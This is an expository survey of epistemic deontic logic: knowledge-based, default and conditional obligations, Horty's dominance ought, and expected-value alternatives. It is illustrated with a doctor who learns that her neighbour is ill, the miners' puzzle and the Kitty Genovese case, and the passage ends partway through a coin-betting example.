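# Knowledge-based obligations and the duty to find out in epistemic deontic logic

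## Obligation, knowledge and choice: the parts these logics combine

Deontic logic is the study of valid reasoning about what is obligatory, permitted or forbidden, and epistemic logic is the study of valid reasoning about knowledge. Epistemic deontic logic combines the two, because what people ought to do often depends on what they know, and because they sometimes ought to know things. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*, illustrate the first point with Uma, a physician who does not know that her neighbour Sam is ill. On their view, she has no obligation to treat him until his daughter Ann tells her about his illness. They contrast this with a hospital where a patient, Mary, is having a heart attack. The hospital cannot plead ignorance, because it has an obligation to be aware of Mary's condition at all times.

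The contrast separates the question of whether ignorance cancels the duty to treat from the question of whether there was an earlier duty to find out. Someone can answer yes to both, in which case Uma does nothing wrong by not treating Sam tonight but may have done wrong by not asking after him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) makes nearly the same distinction between obligations to know something, such as a doctor's obligation to know that an illness has no cure, and obligations that hold given what a person knows.

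### Obligation as truth in the best worlds

A possible world is one complete way things could be, so that every proposition is either true or false in it. In some worlds Sam is ill and Uma treats him, in others he is ill and nobody comes, and in others he is well. The usual semantics for obligation assigns to each world a non-empty set of worlds that are best relative to it. "It ought to be that p", written Op, is true at a world when p is true in all of that world's best worlds. The proposition p is permissible when it is true in at least one of them.

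Nothing guarantees that the actual world is among the best, so Op can be true while p is false. People do neglect their duties, and a logic of obligation has to leave room for that. Three principles do hold:

- O(p → q) → (Op → Oq): if an implication is obligatory and so is its first half, then so is its second half.
- Op → ¬O¬p: nothing is obligatory together with its opposite.
- If p is a theorem of logic, so is Op.

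Together with ordinary propositional logic these make up Standard Deontic Logic. The third principle sounds odd, and logicians keep it mostly for convenience.

Obligation is therefore closed under logical consequence: if q follows logically from p, then Oq follows from Op. This result matters a good deal later on. To prove it, suppose p → q is a theorem. Then O(p → q) is a theorem by the third principle, and the first principle gives Op → Oq. In terms of worlds, if every best world is a p-world and every p-world is a q-world, then every best world is a q-world.

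Ross pointed out in 1941 that, under closure, if someone ought to mail a letter, then he ought to mail it or burn it. He could apparently meet this second obligation by burning the letter. Defenders of closure reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that the weaker statement is true and merely strange to say when one knows the stronger. Others drop the principle. This example alone does not settle whether to keep closure, but closure makes more serious trouble when the obligation is to know something.

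### Knowledge as truth throughout an information set

Knowledge is defined in the same way, but over a different set of worlds. An agent's information set at a world contains every world the agent cannot tell apart from it. "The agent knows that p", written Kp, is true at a world when p is true at every world in the agent's information set there. Suppose Sam is at home and ill, and Uma can hear him through the wall but cannot see him. He is at home in every world in her information set, but ill in some and well in others. She therefore knows that he is at home but not whether he is ill, where knowing whether p means knowing that p or knowing that not p.

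No agent can tell a world apart from itself. If the agent cannot tell the first of two worlds from the second, it cannot tell the second from the first, and the relation also carries over from one pair to the next. The information sets therefore divide the worlds into groups that do not overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) shows that this picture of knowledge corresponds exactly to a logic with the historical name S5. Its laws, in one common presentation, are these:

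- K(p → q) → (Kp → Kq): an agent who knows an implication and knows its first half also knows its second half.
- Kp → p: whatever an agent knows is true.
- Kp → KKp: an agent who knows something knows that it knows it.
- ¬Kp → K¬Kp: an agent who does not know something knows that it does not know it.

The agent also knows every theorem of logic. These are demanding idealisations, and the last law, that an agent who does not know something knows that she does not know it, bears directly on the duty to find out. Uma does not know whether Sam is ill, so by S5 she knows that she does not know. Standard epistemic logic cannot represent a doctor who has never thought about Sam's health, because it treats the agent as aware of every proposition in the model. In S5, Uma therefore cannot be excused on the ground that the question never occurred to her.

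The order of the two operators matters. KOp means that the agent knows that p ought to be the case, which is roughly the knowledge Uma gains when Ann tells her about her father. OKp means that the agent ought to know p, which is the kind of obligation the hospital has towards Mary.

### Choices in branching time

O applies to states of affairs and doesn't specify who should bring them about. "It ought to be that Sam recovers" may be true even when nobody can help him. To express what Uma ought to do, the logic must include agents with choices. These most often come from stit logic ("stit" is short for "sees to it that"), which Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff developed from Arthur Prior's logic of an open future.

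Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, set out the model in full. Moments in time are ordered like a tree, so each moment has a single past but may have several futures. A history is a complete path through the tree and represents one possible course of events. Many histories can pass through the same moment, and whether "Sam will recover" is true at that moment may depend on which history one follows. The semantics therefore assigns truth values at pairs of a moment and a history. Each history also has a numerical value. The logic takes these values as given, and what they measure, whether welfare or something else, is a question for ethics.

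An agent's choices at a moment partition the histories through that moment, so each history belongs to exactly one choice. When Uma decides to visit Sam, she narrows the possible futures to those in which she visits him, and other people and chance determine which of those occurs. The model requires that if two histories stay together beyond the present moment, no present choice can separate them. It also requires that agents choose independently, so that whatever each of them picks, at least one history is compatible with all the picks.

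The stit operator lets us write "Uma sees to it that p" as [Uma]p. This is true at a given moment and history when p is true on every history in the choice Uma is making, so her choice guarantees p whatever anybody else does. This version, the Chellas stit, has the side effect that Uma sees to it that two and two make four. A stricter version, the deliberative stit, avoids this by also requiring that p be false on some history through the moment, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Action* explains.

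The formula □p means that p is settled, or true on every history through the moment, and ◇p means that p is true on at least one of those histories. So ◇[Uma]p means that Uma is able to see to it that p, because at least one of her choices guarantees p.

### Horty's account of what an agent ought to do

The philosopher John Horty showed that "Uma ought to see to it that p" cannot be defined as O[Uma]p, with the best histories through the moment taken as the best worlds. Suppose someone with 5 dollars can keep them, or gamble and end up with either 10 dollars or nothing. It ought to be that he gambles, because he gambles in the best history, where he ends up with 10 dollars. But these facts alone don't show that he ought to gamble, since he may well lose everything.

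Horty (1996), in *Agency and obligation*, replaced the best histories with a dominance ordering borrowed from decision theory, and his 2001 book *Agency and Deontic Logic* develops the account. A choice is better, on this view, if it does at least as well whatever the other agents do. An example with two agents shows how it works. Uma now knows that Sam is ill. She can visit him, send a colleague or do nothing. At the same moment Ann decides whether to stay in with her father or go out. Each combination contains one history, with these values:

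| Uma's choice | Ann stays in | Ann goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Visit Sam | 10 | 4 |
| Send a colleague | 8 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 7 | 0 |

Horty compares choices column by column. If Ann stays in, visiting (10) and sending a colleague (8) are both better than doing nothing (7). If she goes out, they are again both better (4 and 6 against 0). So each dominates doing nothing. Neither dominates the other, because visiting is better in the first column and worse in the second. A cruder test would call one choice better than another only if its worst history were at least as good as the other's best. By that test, no choice here is better than any other, since a visit might yield only 4 and sending a colleague only 6, while even doing nothing might yield 7.

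The course notes *Session 10* give the definition in terms of dominance between choices. For an agent i, a choice K₁ weakly dominates a choice K₂ if, for every combination of choices by the other agents, every history that K₁ leaves open under that combination is at least as good as every history that K₂ leaves open under it. K₁ strongly dominates K₂ if K₁ weakly dominates K₂ and K₂ does not weakly dominate K₁. A choice is optimal when no alternative strongly dominates it. "Agent i ought to see to it that p", written ⊙[i]p, is true when p is true on every history in every optimal choice.

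Uma's optimal choices are to visit and to send a colleague. Both guarantee that a doctor examines Sam, so she ought to see to that. She has no obligation to go herself. Under the rejected definition, she would have been obliged to go, because she goes in the single best history, which is worth 10. The gambler's two choices are both optimal, so he has no obligation either way, as one would hope.

Dominance reasoning is safe only if the columns (the possible circumstances) do not depend on the rows (the agent's options). *Session 10* takes an example from Horty about a student who values passing without work at 6, passing with work at 4, failing without work at 2 and failing with work at 0. Slacking is better for her whether she passes or fails, so dominance reasoning favours it, but studying makes her much more likely to pass. If her chance of passing is 80 per cent with study and 10 per cent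 without, the expected value (the probability-weighted average of the outcomes) is 3.2 for studying and 2.4 for slacking. Horty's definition avoids the mistake because its columns are other agents' independent choices, and passing an exam is not such a choice. But the definition contains no probabilities, so it cannot settle questions that depend on them.

### Objective and subjective oughts, and what "can" requires

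Horty's definition ranks Uma's choices by their actual values at the moment she is actually in, regardless of what she knows. It therefore gives an objective ought, which is what is best for her to do given all the facts, rather than a subjective ought, which is what is best given only what she knows.

To see them come apart, leave Ann out and go back to Uma before anyone has told her anything. She can give Sam a medicine or leave him alone. If he is ill, the medicine leads to a history worth 10 and leaving him alone to one worth 0. If he is well, the medicine does some harm and the values are 2 and 8. Sam is in fact ill, so objectively she ought to give him the medicine. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen obtain the subjective ought by comparing actions across all the situations the agent cannot tell apart, and across these two neither action dominates. Uma has no subjective obligation to give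 the medicine and none to withhold it. (Their dominance ordering leaves out the columns for other agents, which makes no difference where only one agent is choosing.)

Probabilities would give a firmer answer. If Uma puts the chance that Sam is ill at one in ten, giving the medicine has an expected value of 2.8 and leaving him alone has one of 7.2. The medicine has the higher expected value only when that chance exceeds three in eight. On either approach, ignorance removes the subjective duty to treat but not the objective one.

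Much of the dispute about whether this is the right result depends on the principle that "ought" implies "can". Van Berkel and Lyon (2020), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, distinguish ten readings of it. A weak reading requires only that what is obligatory be possible, Op → ◇p. A stronger one requires that the agent be able to bring it about, ⊙[i]p → ◇[i]p. Horty's ought satisfies this stronger reading because an agent with finitely many choices always has at least one optimal choice, and if ⊙[i]p is true, that choice guarantees p.

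For an ignorant agent, ability in this sense may not be enough. Uma objectively ought to see to it that Sam gets whatever his condition calls for, and she knows this, since the obligation holds whether he is ill or well. One of her two choices would fulfil it, but she cannot do so knowingly because she cannot tell which one. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore hold that an agent subjectively ought to do something only if she can do it knowingly, a condition that becomes important in Horty's puzzles about betting on a hidden coin. By that standard, Uma has no subjective duty tonight to give Sam the right treatment. A duty to ring his doorbell and ask how he is would meet this condition, because she can do that knowingly whatever the answer is.

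## Obligation as knowing which action is good

The central idea of the logic that Pacuit and colleagues published in 2006 is that an agent has an obligation to perform an action when she knows that the action is good. To make this precise, they need to explain what makes an action good and how an agent comes to know that it is. In their logic, an agent's knowledge comes from the events she has witnessed, whereas the stit models of the previous section take it as given.

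### Events, histories and the protocol

The story of Uma and Sam has four possible events. Sam vomits (v), Ann tells Uma that her father is ill (m), Uma treats Sam or offers to (r), and the clock ticks and nothing else happens (c). A global history is a complete, endless sequence of these events, such as c, v, m, r, c, c, …. Hₜ stands for the first t events of the history H.

Agents differ in which kinds of event they see. Ann sees all four, Sam sees everything except m, and Uma sees everything except v. An agent's local history is the global history so far, with a tick (c) in place of each event the agent did not see. If Sam vomits at the second moment and nobody tells Uma, the global history c, v, c gives her the local history c, c, c. She would have the same local history if Sam had been well all along. An agent's information set at time t contains every history that gives the agent the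 same local history up to t as the actual one. As before, the agent knows whatever is true in every history in that set.

The ticks keep all local histories the same length, so everyone always knows what time it is. Nobody forgets anything, because local histories only get longer. Pacuit and colleagues make both assumptions to keep the exposition simple. The distinction between global and local histories matters only when people miss events. Uckelman's *Reasoning About Obligations in Obligationes* adapts the approach to medieval disputations and drops the distinction, because both disputants hear every move.

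The last ingredient is the protocol, the set of all histories that can occur. In the example, v, m and r each occur at most once, and m occurs only after v. Because of this restriction, Uma knows that Sam is ill when she hears Ann's message m, even though she never sees him vomit. If the protocol also contained a history in which Ann invents the illness, and Uma could not rule that history out, she would hear m and still not know whether Sam is ill.

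### From good actions to obligations

Actions are events that belong to one agent, so only Uma can perform r. Agents always know which actions are open to them, which limits what can count as an action. Someone who does not know whether the power is back on knows that she can flip the switch but not that she can turn on the light, so only flipping the switch can count as one of her actions.

Histories have numerical values, as in the stit models, though here only the ranking of the numbers matters. Write Best(Hₜ) for the set of highest-valued histories that continue Hₜ, and a(Hₜ) for the set of continuations in which the agent performs a. The definitions are then:

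- The action a is good at Hₜ, written G(a), when every history in Best(Hₜ) is also in a(Hₜ).
- An agent may perform a at Hₜ when at least one history in Best(Hₜ) is in a(Hₜ).
- Agent i has a knowledge-based obligation to perform a when a is one of i's own actions and KᵢG(a) is true, which means that a is good in every situation in i's information set.

Whether an action is good does not depend on what anyone knows. Knowledge enters only through the operator Kᵢ, which requires checking each situation the agent cannot rule out separately. Actions are compared situation by situation for the same reason that Horty compares them column by column. In Pacuit and colleagues' example, a person who does not know whether she is rich should exercise if she benefits from it either way, even though being rich and lazy is better than being poor and fit.

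Knowledge implies truth, so KᵢG(a) implies G(a), and nobody has a knowledge-based obligation to do something that is not in fact good. By the S5 laws, an agent always knows whether she has such an obligation. An action can be good without anyone knowing that it is, in which case nobody has a knowledge-based obligation to perform it. Similarly, an agent who knows that one of two actions is good, but not which, has no such obligation to perform either one.

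### Uma before and after the message

Pacuit and colleagues stipulate the following values for complete histories:

| | Uma treats Sam | Uma never treats Sam |
|---|---|---|
| Sam stays healthy | 1 | 2 |
| Sam falls ill | 1 | 0 |

An offer to treat a healthy man lowers the value because it embarrasses the doctor. (The stipulation omits histories in which Uma makes her offer first and Sam falls ill later, but nothing here turns on them.)

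Suppose Sam has vomited and Ann has not yet spoken. Treatment is good, because the best continuations have value 1 and Uma treats Sam in all of them. But her information set also contains histories in which Sam has not vomited. The best continuations of those histories have value 2, and in them Sam stays well and Uma does not treat him. Treatment is therefore not good in every history in her information set, so KᵤG(r) is false and she has no obligation to treat him.

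Then Ann speaks. Every history in Uma's information set now contains m, and therefore v before it. None of them contains r yet, since she would have noticed treating him. In each of these histories the best continuations include treatment, so KᵤG(r) is true and Uma has an obligation to treat Sam. The message works by removing the histories in which he is healthy, and anything else that removed them would have done just as well. In this model, Uma has the obligation exactly when she knows that Sam is ill and still untreated and she is able to treat him. (Whether Ann had a duty to speak is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

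This argument depends on what it means to perform an action. Pacuit and colleagues allow two readings, and the choice between them depends on the application. On the next-moment reading, a(Hₜ) contains only histories in which a is the next event. On the eventual reading, it contains every history in which a occurs at some time after t.

With the values in the table, the result holds only on the eventual reading. Treating Sam at once and treating him next week are both worth 1, so some of the best continuations begin with a clock tick. On the next-moment reading, Uma does not count as performing r in these histories. G(r) would then be false even while Sam is ill, and Uma would have no obligation even after Ann had told her everything. The eventual reading avoids this problem, but the obligation it yields has no deadline. Uma must treat Sam eventually, but she does not violate the obligation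 by delaying, however long she does so.

The other remedy is to assign lower values to histories in which Uma treats Sam later. A history in which she treats him d moments after he vomits is worth 1/d, and the other values stay the same. If he vomits at moment 1 and Ann speaks at moment 2, treatment at moment 3 gives 1/2, treatment at moment 4 gives 1/3, and no treatment gives 0. The best continuations are now those in which she treats him immediately, so G(r) is also true on the next-moment reading. She still has no obligation before the message, because in the histories where Sam is healthy it remains best not to treat him.

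The proof in the 2006 paper seems to assume something of this kind. It sorts the histories by whether Uma treats Sam at the next moment and gives the highest value in each group. If Sam is ill, that value is 2 for treating him and 1 for not treating him; if he is well, the values are reversed. These numbers do not match the stipulated values, under which the maximum if Sam is ill would be 1 whether Uma treats him now or leaves it until later. But they preserve the order that the argument uses, in which treating Sam ranks above not treating him if he is ill and below it if he is well.

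A smaller discrepancy is that the stipulated values break Pacuit and colleagues' requirement that histories which agree for long enough be close in value. A history in which Sam waits forever is worth 0, while one in which Uma treats him after a million ticks is worth 1. This is harmless because the definition of a good action requires only that every situation have a best continuation, and one always exists when there are only three values.

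### Why information can only add obligations

Learning something never cancels a knowledge-based obligation. Suppose that, at a fixed moment, an agent's information set is S before she learns something and S′ afterwards. Learning rules situations out and never brings them back, so S′ is a subset of S. If she had an obligation to perform a, then a was good in every situation in S. It is therefore good in every situation in S′, and she still has the obligation. She may also acquire new obligations, as Uma does when Ann speaks, because an action that was not good somewhere in S may be good everywhere in S′. Pacuit explains in *Knowledge in strategic situations* that an obligation of this kind has the logical form of a universal statement about the agent's information set, and that shrinking the set can make such a statement true but never false.

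The proof holds the moment fixed, but in the model information arrives as an event, and events take time. By the next moment the facts may have changed, which can change which actions are good. Uma's obligation to treat Sam ends because she has treated him, not because she has learnt anything. On the eventual reading, an obligation to perform *a* carries over to the next moment if, in every situation the agent still cannot rule out, the event that has just occurred is not *a*, and it leaves open at least one of the continuations that were best before it. The best continuations are then the earlier best ones that begin with this event, and *a* still lies ahead in all of them. Once Uma knows that Sam is ill, a tick of the clock meets both conditions, so her obligation lasts until she treats him.

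Pacuit and colleagues call obligations of this kind absolute and point out that some ordinary obligations are different. Suppose Uma's patient has a condition that two drugs, d and d′, can treat. Drug d has the better record, and she is about to inject it. Unknown to her, the patient is allergic to d and needs d′ instead. A nurse, Rebecca, knows about the allergy and tells her. It seems that Uma ought to give d until Rebecca speaks and d′ afterwards. But then new information has removed an obligation, which the proof rules out.

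Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, puts success rates on a case of this form, in per cent:

| | Drug d | Drug d′ |
|---|---|---|
| No allergy | 100 | 40 |
| Allergy | 0 | 40 |

Before Rebecca speaks, Uma cannot rule out either row. Drug d is good in the top row and d′ in the bottom row, so she knows that one of them is the right drug but not which. She therefore has no knowledge-based obligation to give any medicine. Once she hears about the allergy, only the bottom row remains, and she acquires an obligation to give d′. The definition explains this new obligation, but not the earlier duty to give d that she loses. It could not have given her an absolute duty to give d, because that would imply that d really was the best drug for this patient, and it was not.

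### Default obligations

Pacuit and colleagues respond by replacing knowledge with justified belief. They borrow the system of spheres, which Adam Grove introduced in 1988 in work on how beliefs change. A system of spheres is a series of nested sets of histories that together make up the whole protocol. The innermost sphere holds the most ordinary histories, and each larger sphere adds stranger ones.

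An agent's justified beliefs depend on the smallest sphere that contains at least one history compatible with her local history. The compatible histories in that sphere are the ones she finds plausible. She justifiably believes that p, written Bᵢp, when p is true in all of them. She has a default obligation to perform a when a is one of her own actions and BᵢG(a) is true.

The allergy example needs only two spheres. The inner one contains the histories in which the patient has no allergy, and the outer one contains all the histories. Before Rebecca speaks, some histories in the inner sphere are compatible with everything Uma has observed. In all of these d is good, so she has a default obligation to give d. After Rebecca speaks, no history in the inner sphere is compatible with what Uma has observed, so she has to move to the outer sphere. The only compatible histories there are those with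 the allergy, in which d′ is good and d is not. She therefore loses her default obligation to give d and gains one to give d′, which is also knowledge-based.

Justified belief in this sense can be false, as Uma's belief about drug d was, but the agent always believes that she has the beliefs she has and lacks the ones she lacks. She justifiably believes whatever she knows, so every knowledge-based obligation is also a default obligation. A simpler version in Pacuit's survey divides histories into normal and unusual ones. That division is enough for the allergy example, but a second surprise on top of the first would require more spheres.

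The construction also applies beyond the allergy case. In the example of Sam and Uma, Ann is truthful in every possible history, which no one can assume of a real informant. Suppose instead that the protocol contains histories in which Ann lies, all of them in the outer sphere. Her message then gives Uma a justified belief that Sam is ill, but not knowledge, and a default obligation to treat him that would vanish if Uma learned that Ann had lied. Most obligations that people acquire by being told things are surely of this sort, and duties that strictly require knowledge will be rare outside the model.

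Spheres also have a weakness, because they rank histories by plausibility regardless of the stakes. Suppose drug d kills allergic patients, and that outcome has a value of −10,000 instead of 0. Uma still has a default obligation to give d as long as the allergy stays in the outer sphere. But if one patient in a hundred has the allergy, the expected value of d is −1, compared with 40 for d′.

### Chance and the second-best action

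The definition of a good action has a deeper problem. An agent has to consider every past that is compatible with what she has seen, but only the best futures of each past count. The gambler from the previous section can keep his 5 dollars or stake them. If the draw takes place after he bets, he gambles and wins in every best future. Gambling is therefore good, and he knows that it is, so he has a knowledge-based obligation to gamble, which is the result Horty set out to avoid.

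Now suppose the draw has already happened but he has not seen the result. Gambling is good in the situations where he will win and keeping the money is good in the others, so he has no obligation either way. It is hard to see why a duty to gamble should depend on whether the draw comes just before the bet or just after it. Pacuit and colleagues describe their notion of good actions as generalising Horty's dominance, but the two accounts disagree when the draw comes after the bet, and Horty's gives the better answer.

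The definition can also miss an obligation that seems clear. In the miners' puzzle, which Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane made well known and Cignarale analyses, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and water is about to flood the shafts. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one saves nobody, and blocking neither saves nine. Most people think that a rescuer who does not know where the miners are ought to block neither. But blocking neither is not the best action in any situation she considers possible, so it is not a good action. She therefore cannot know that it is good, and it cannot be a knowledge-based obligation. Spheres do not help, because blocking neither is not the best action in the plausible situations either.

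The definition uses only the ranking of histories, so it gives the same result whether blocking neither shaft saves nine miners or only one. To tell these cases apart, a logic has to use the sizes of the values and some measure of how likely the situations are. Cignarale's logic requires the action with the highest expected value and treats all the situations an agent cannot rule out as equally likely. Blocking neither shaft then scores 9 and blocking either one scores 5. The same rule handles the two drugs without any spheres. Before the doctor hears of the allergy, d scores 50 and d′ scores 40. Afterwards d scores 0 and d′ is unchanged, so her obligation changes from d to d′, as it should. Equal likelihood is a crude assumption for a rare allergy, but it doesn't affect the result here, because d has the higher expected value whenever the chance of an allergy is below 60 per cent.

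### One agent at a time, with one scale of values

Pacuit and colleagues let only one agent act at each moment. They admit that Ann could put the kettle on while Uma treats her father, but they exclude such simultaneous actions to keep the semantics manageable. The simplification affects perhaps their best-known application, their analysis of the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964. By the account they follow, at least 38 neighbours heard or saw some of the attack, and 35 minutes passed before anyone called the police. (Later researchers have doubted that so many people understood what was happening.) One neighbour, Mr Koshkin, wanted to call, but his wife told him there must have been 30 calls already.

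On this analysis, every neighbour knew that the good histories were those in which somebody called. In many of these histories somebody else called, so calling was not a good action, in the defined sense, for any single neighbour. None of them had even a default obligation, although as a group they had to do something. A man alone on a beach who sees a boy drowning is in a different position, because by default he assumes that only he can help.

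This works if waiting for another neighbour to call is as good as calling. During a stabbing, delay is harmful, and the order of turns then matters. If the neighbour whose turn it is knows that nobody has called, he calls now in the best continuations, so he is obliged to call. Nobody has that obligation only if the neighbours choose simultaneously, which the model excludes, or if each thinks it plausible that someone has already called. Mrs Koshkin did think so, which makes the analysis a reasonable account of her. But her excuse then comes from a belief about earlier calls, and the size of the crowd matters only because it makes that belief plausible. The stit models of Ramírez Abarca and Broersen let all agents choose at once and can represent the neighbours directly.

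The agents also share a single value function, so what is best for one is best for all. This assumption fits Uma and Ann, who both want Sam to recover, but Pacuit and colleagues acknowledge that it does not fit a hospital, which has to use rules, rewards and punishments to get its staff to behave as if they had the same values.

Pacuit and colleagues also assume it is common knowledge that everyone is ethical, meaning that everyone's own preferences match the shared values, everyone knows this, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Ann needs some such assumption to predict what Uma will do with her message. They build it into the protocol by leaving out the histories in which Uma knows that Sam is ill and fails to treat him. This is fine for forecasting Uma's behaviour, but it makes the result trivial when the aim is to test her own obligation, because on the eventual reading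 r is bound to be good if every remaining history contains it, whatever the values are. It also makes the obligation impossible to violate. The argument about Uma is informative only if the protocol still contains histories in which she neglects Sam.

### The missing axioms

The 2006 paper gives a semantics that determines which formulas are valid, but no sound and complete set of axioms, meaning one from which all and only the valid formulas follow. Pacuit and colleagues name finding such a set as the main technical problem they leave open. They propose to start from Halpern, van der Meyden and Vardi's complete axioms for knowledge and time, and to add principles that connect knowledge with obligation. Some of these are easy to find, such as the principle that G(a) implies that the agent can perform a, which holds because there is always at least one best continuation.

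The difficulty lies in the assumption that everyone is ethical, which is most naturally stated with an operator for common knowledge. When agents forget nothing and share a clock, a logic of knowledge and time with that operator has no complete set of axioms that a computer could list, so any solution has to capture the assumption without the operator.

Nobody appears to have published such a solution in the twenty years since, but several related logics have complete axioms. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen prove completeness for their logic of objective and subjective oughts, which has simultaneous choices and no events or messages. Rong and Ding (2025) prove it for a stit logic of time and obligation, and also show that an algorithm can decide which of its formulas are valid. Their semantics uses interpreted systems, which are closely related to history-based models, but the logic is about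 legal duties and powers, not what agents know.

Cignarale offers axioms for the expected-value logic, which like the 2006 model has one agent choosing at each point and one scale of values. The axiom for negation needs correcting as printed. O(a | p) is true when a is a best action and p holds after it. The axiom makes O(a | ¬p) equivalent to the conjunction of "a is possible" and ¬O(a | p). If a is possible but not best, O(a | p) and O(a | ¬p) are both false, so the first side of the equivalence is false and the second is true. Adding the condition that a is a best action to the second side fixes the axiom.

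The logic in *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation* (Grossi, Kooi and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to a replacement. The paper retells the story of Uma, Sam and Ann and gives sound and complete axioms, but it uses a different concept of obligation. Its obligations are conditional on what the agent knows, and new events can remove them.

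## How new information creates and cancels conditional obligations

An agent keeps a knowledge-based obligation whatever they learn, so Pacuit and colleagues needed default obligations to explain how a doctor can lose a duty to give a drug. Another approach starts from conditional obligations, such as "if Sam is ill, Uma ought to treat him", which take effect once the agent knows the condition holds. Xingchi Su presented such a logic in *Knowledge-based Conditional Obligation*, published in Advances in Modal Logic's *Short Papers* (2020). A year later, Grossi and colleagues, including Su, added events to it.

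### Conditional obligations inside an information set

Su starts from a conditional that Bengt Hansson introduced in 1969. Hansson ranks all possible worlds from better to worse. He defines O(q | p), read as "given p, it ought to be that q", as true when q is true in all the best worlds where p is true. The definition doesn't depend on what anyone knows, so two people with different information have the same conditional obligations.

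Su compares only the worlds that the agent cannot rule out, which make up the agent's information set. Oᵢ(q | p) means that q is obligatory for agent i given p. It is true at a world w when q is true in all the best p-worlds in i's information set at w. A p-world is best if no other p-world in the set is strictly better. Su's unconditional obligation, Oᵢq, is the case where the condition is true in every world, so it requires q to be true in all the best worlds in i's information set.

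Suppose that if Sam is ill, it is best that a specialist treats him and next best that Uma does. By Hansson's definition, the specialist ought to treat Sam, given that he is ill. But Uma knows that the specialist is abroad, so her information set contains no world in which the specialist treats Sam. By Su's definition, it is therefore obligatory for Uma that she treats Sam herself, given that he is ill.

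The same example shows why epistemic detachment, the inference from "if p, you ought to do q" and "you know p" to "you ought to do q", fails for Hansson's conditional. Uma may know that Sam is ill, but in the best worlds she cannot rule out, she is still the one who treats him. For Su's conditional the inference is valid. If i knows p, every world in i's information set is a p-world, so the best p-worlds in the set are the best worlds in the set. If Oᵢ(q | p) is also true, then q is true in all of them, which is what Oᵢq means. The truth of p alone would not be enough, because as long as Uma doesn't know that Sam is ill, her information set contains worlds in which he is well, and those may be the best ones.

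All the worlds in an agent's information set share that set, so Oᵢ(q | p) is true in all of them or in none. Agents therefore always know their own conditional obligations. Uma may not know whether Sam is ill, but she knows what she ought to do if he is. The logic models ignorance of facts but not of norms.

Two of Su's axioms look odd. One is Oᵢ(p | p), and the other implies that whatever an agent knows is obligatory, so that once Uma knows Sam is ill, it ought to be that he is ill. The first also holds for Hansson's conditional. *Unsettling preferential semantics* (2020) reports a common view that this principle is harmless when nobody can change the condition but quite inappropriate when somebody can. Nobody can change the fact that Sam fell ill this morning, but Uma can get him treated, so it would be absurd to conclude that, given that he goes untreated, he ought to go untreated. Oᵢq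 is easier to accept if we read it as "q is true in the best outcomes that i cannot rule out" and count it as a duty only when i can still affect whether q is true.

### Adding to the condition

An obligation that holds given p may not hold given p and a further condition. Consider again the two drugs, where d is better unless the patient has an allergy, which Uma cannot rule out. Given that the patient has the disease, the best worlds in her information set are those in which he has no allergy and she gives him d, so she ought to give d. Adding the allergy to the condition excludes all of these worlds, and in the best remaining worlds she gives d′. When the nurse tells her about the allergy, epistemic detachment yields a duty to give d′, and she no longer has a duty to give d.

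If any two worlds are comparable, a further fact r can defeat an obligation conditional on p only if r is false in all the best p-worlds in the information set. Learning r is then unwelcome, because it rules out all of those worlds. If r is true in at least one of them, the best worlds in which p and r are both true are among the best p-worlds, so whatever was obligatory given p is still obligatory given both p and r.

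Default obligations, by contrast, are cancelled by implausible news. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Dynamic Epistemic Logic* defines conditional belief in this way: an agent believes q given p when q is true at the most plausible p-worlds consistent with its information. Su's definition has the same form but uses the best worlds instead of the most plausible ones.

The 2006 definition finds the best continuations of each situation separately, whereas Su's picks the best worlds from the whole information set at once, regardless of how plausible they are. The drawback is that, under Su's definition, Uma ought to give d even if the patient is almost certainly allergic, because in the best world she cannot rule out, he isn't allergic and d cures him. Similarly, the gambler with 5 dollars ought to gamble, whether the draw comes before or after his bet, because he wins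 in the best world.

Su's definition handles the miners' puzzle worse than the 2006 definition. In the best worlds the rescuer blocks the shaft that the miners are in, so under Su's definition she is obliged to block one shaft or the other, whereas under the 2006 definition she merely had no duty to block neither. The logic works well for Uma and Sam, where assuming the best case does no harm, but it is a poor guide to risky choices.

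### Fixed norms and changing worlds

Su's logic describes a single moment, so it can express what Uma ought to do given that Sam is ill, but not the event of Ann telling her so. The idea that a fact narrows down a ranked set of worlds is older. In *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013), each sentence corresponds to an operation on such a set, and factual sentences "zoom in" on part of it. Grossi and colleagues combine this kind of change with agents who may learn different things from the same event.

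They derive the ranking of worlds from a priority structure, which is a finite list of norms in order of importance. A more important norm always implies the less important ones. One world is at least as good as another if it satisfies every norm that the other satisfies. In Uma's case, the first norm is that Sam is well, and the second is that he is well or gets treatment. Worlds in which he is well satisfy both norms, worlds in which he is ill and Uma treats him satisfy only the second, and worlds in which he is ill and she doesn't treat him satisfy neither. Unlike in the 2006 model, treating him when he is well doesn't make a world rank lower.

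An action model describes what might be happening. It contains one or more events, and for each agent it specifies which events the agent cannot tell apart. Each event has a precondition, which must be true for the event to occur, and may have postconditions, which are the facts it changes. The updated model comes from the old one in four steps:

1. Pair each world with each event whose precondition is true in it. These pairs are the new worlds.
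2. An agent cannot tell two pairs apart if it could not tell the two worlds apart and cannot tell the two events apart.
3. Change the facts in each pair as the event's postconditions require, and leave the rest alone.
4. Rank the new worlds by the same norms as before.

The model of the call for help has four worlds, one for each combination of Sam being ill or well and Uma treating him or not. Before the call, the best worlds are the two in which Sam is well. Uma treats him in one and not in the other, so she has no obligation either way, but she already has a conditional obligation to treat him if he is ill. Then Ann shouts in the street that her father, Sam, is ill. The action model for her shout has one event, which has the precondition that Sam is ill and changes no facts. Only the two worlds in which he is ill remain. Uma treats him in the better one, so she now has an unconditional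 obligation to treat him.

### The coin under the cup

In the second story, Fumio and Chiyo have to bet on a coin under a cup. The only norm is to bet correctly. Neither can see the coin, so neither has an obligation to bet on heads or an obligation to bet on tails. Chiyo then lifts the cup, looks, and uses sleight of hand to make sure the coin lies heads up. Fumio sees her look but doesn't know whether she has turned the coin.

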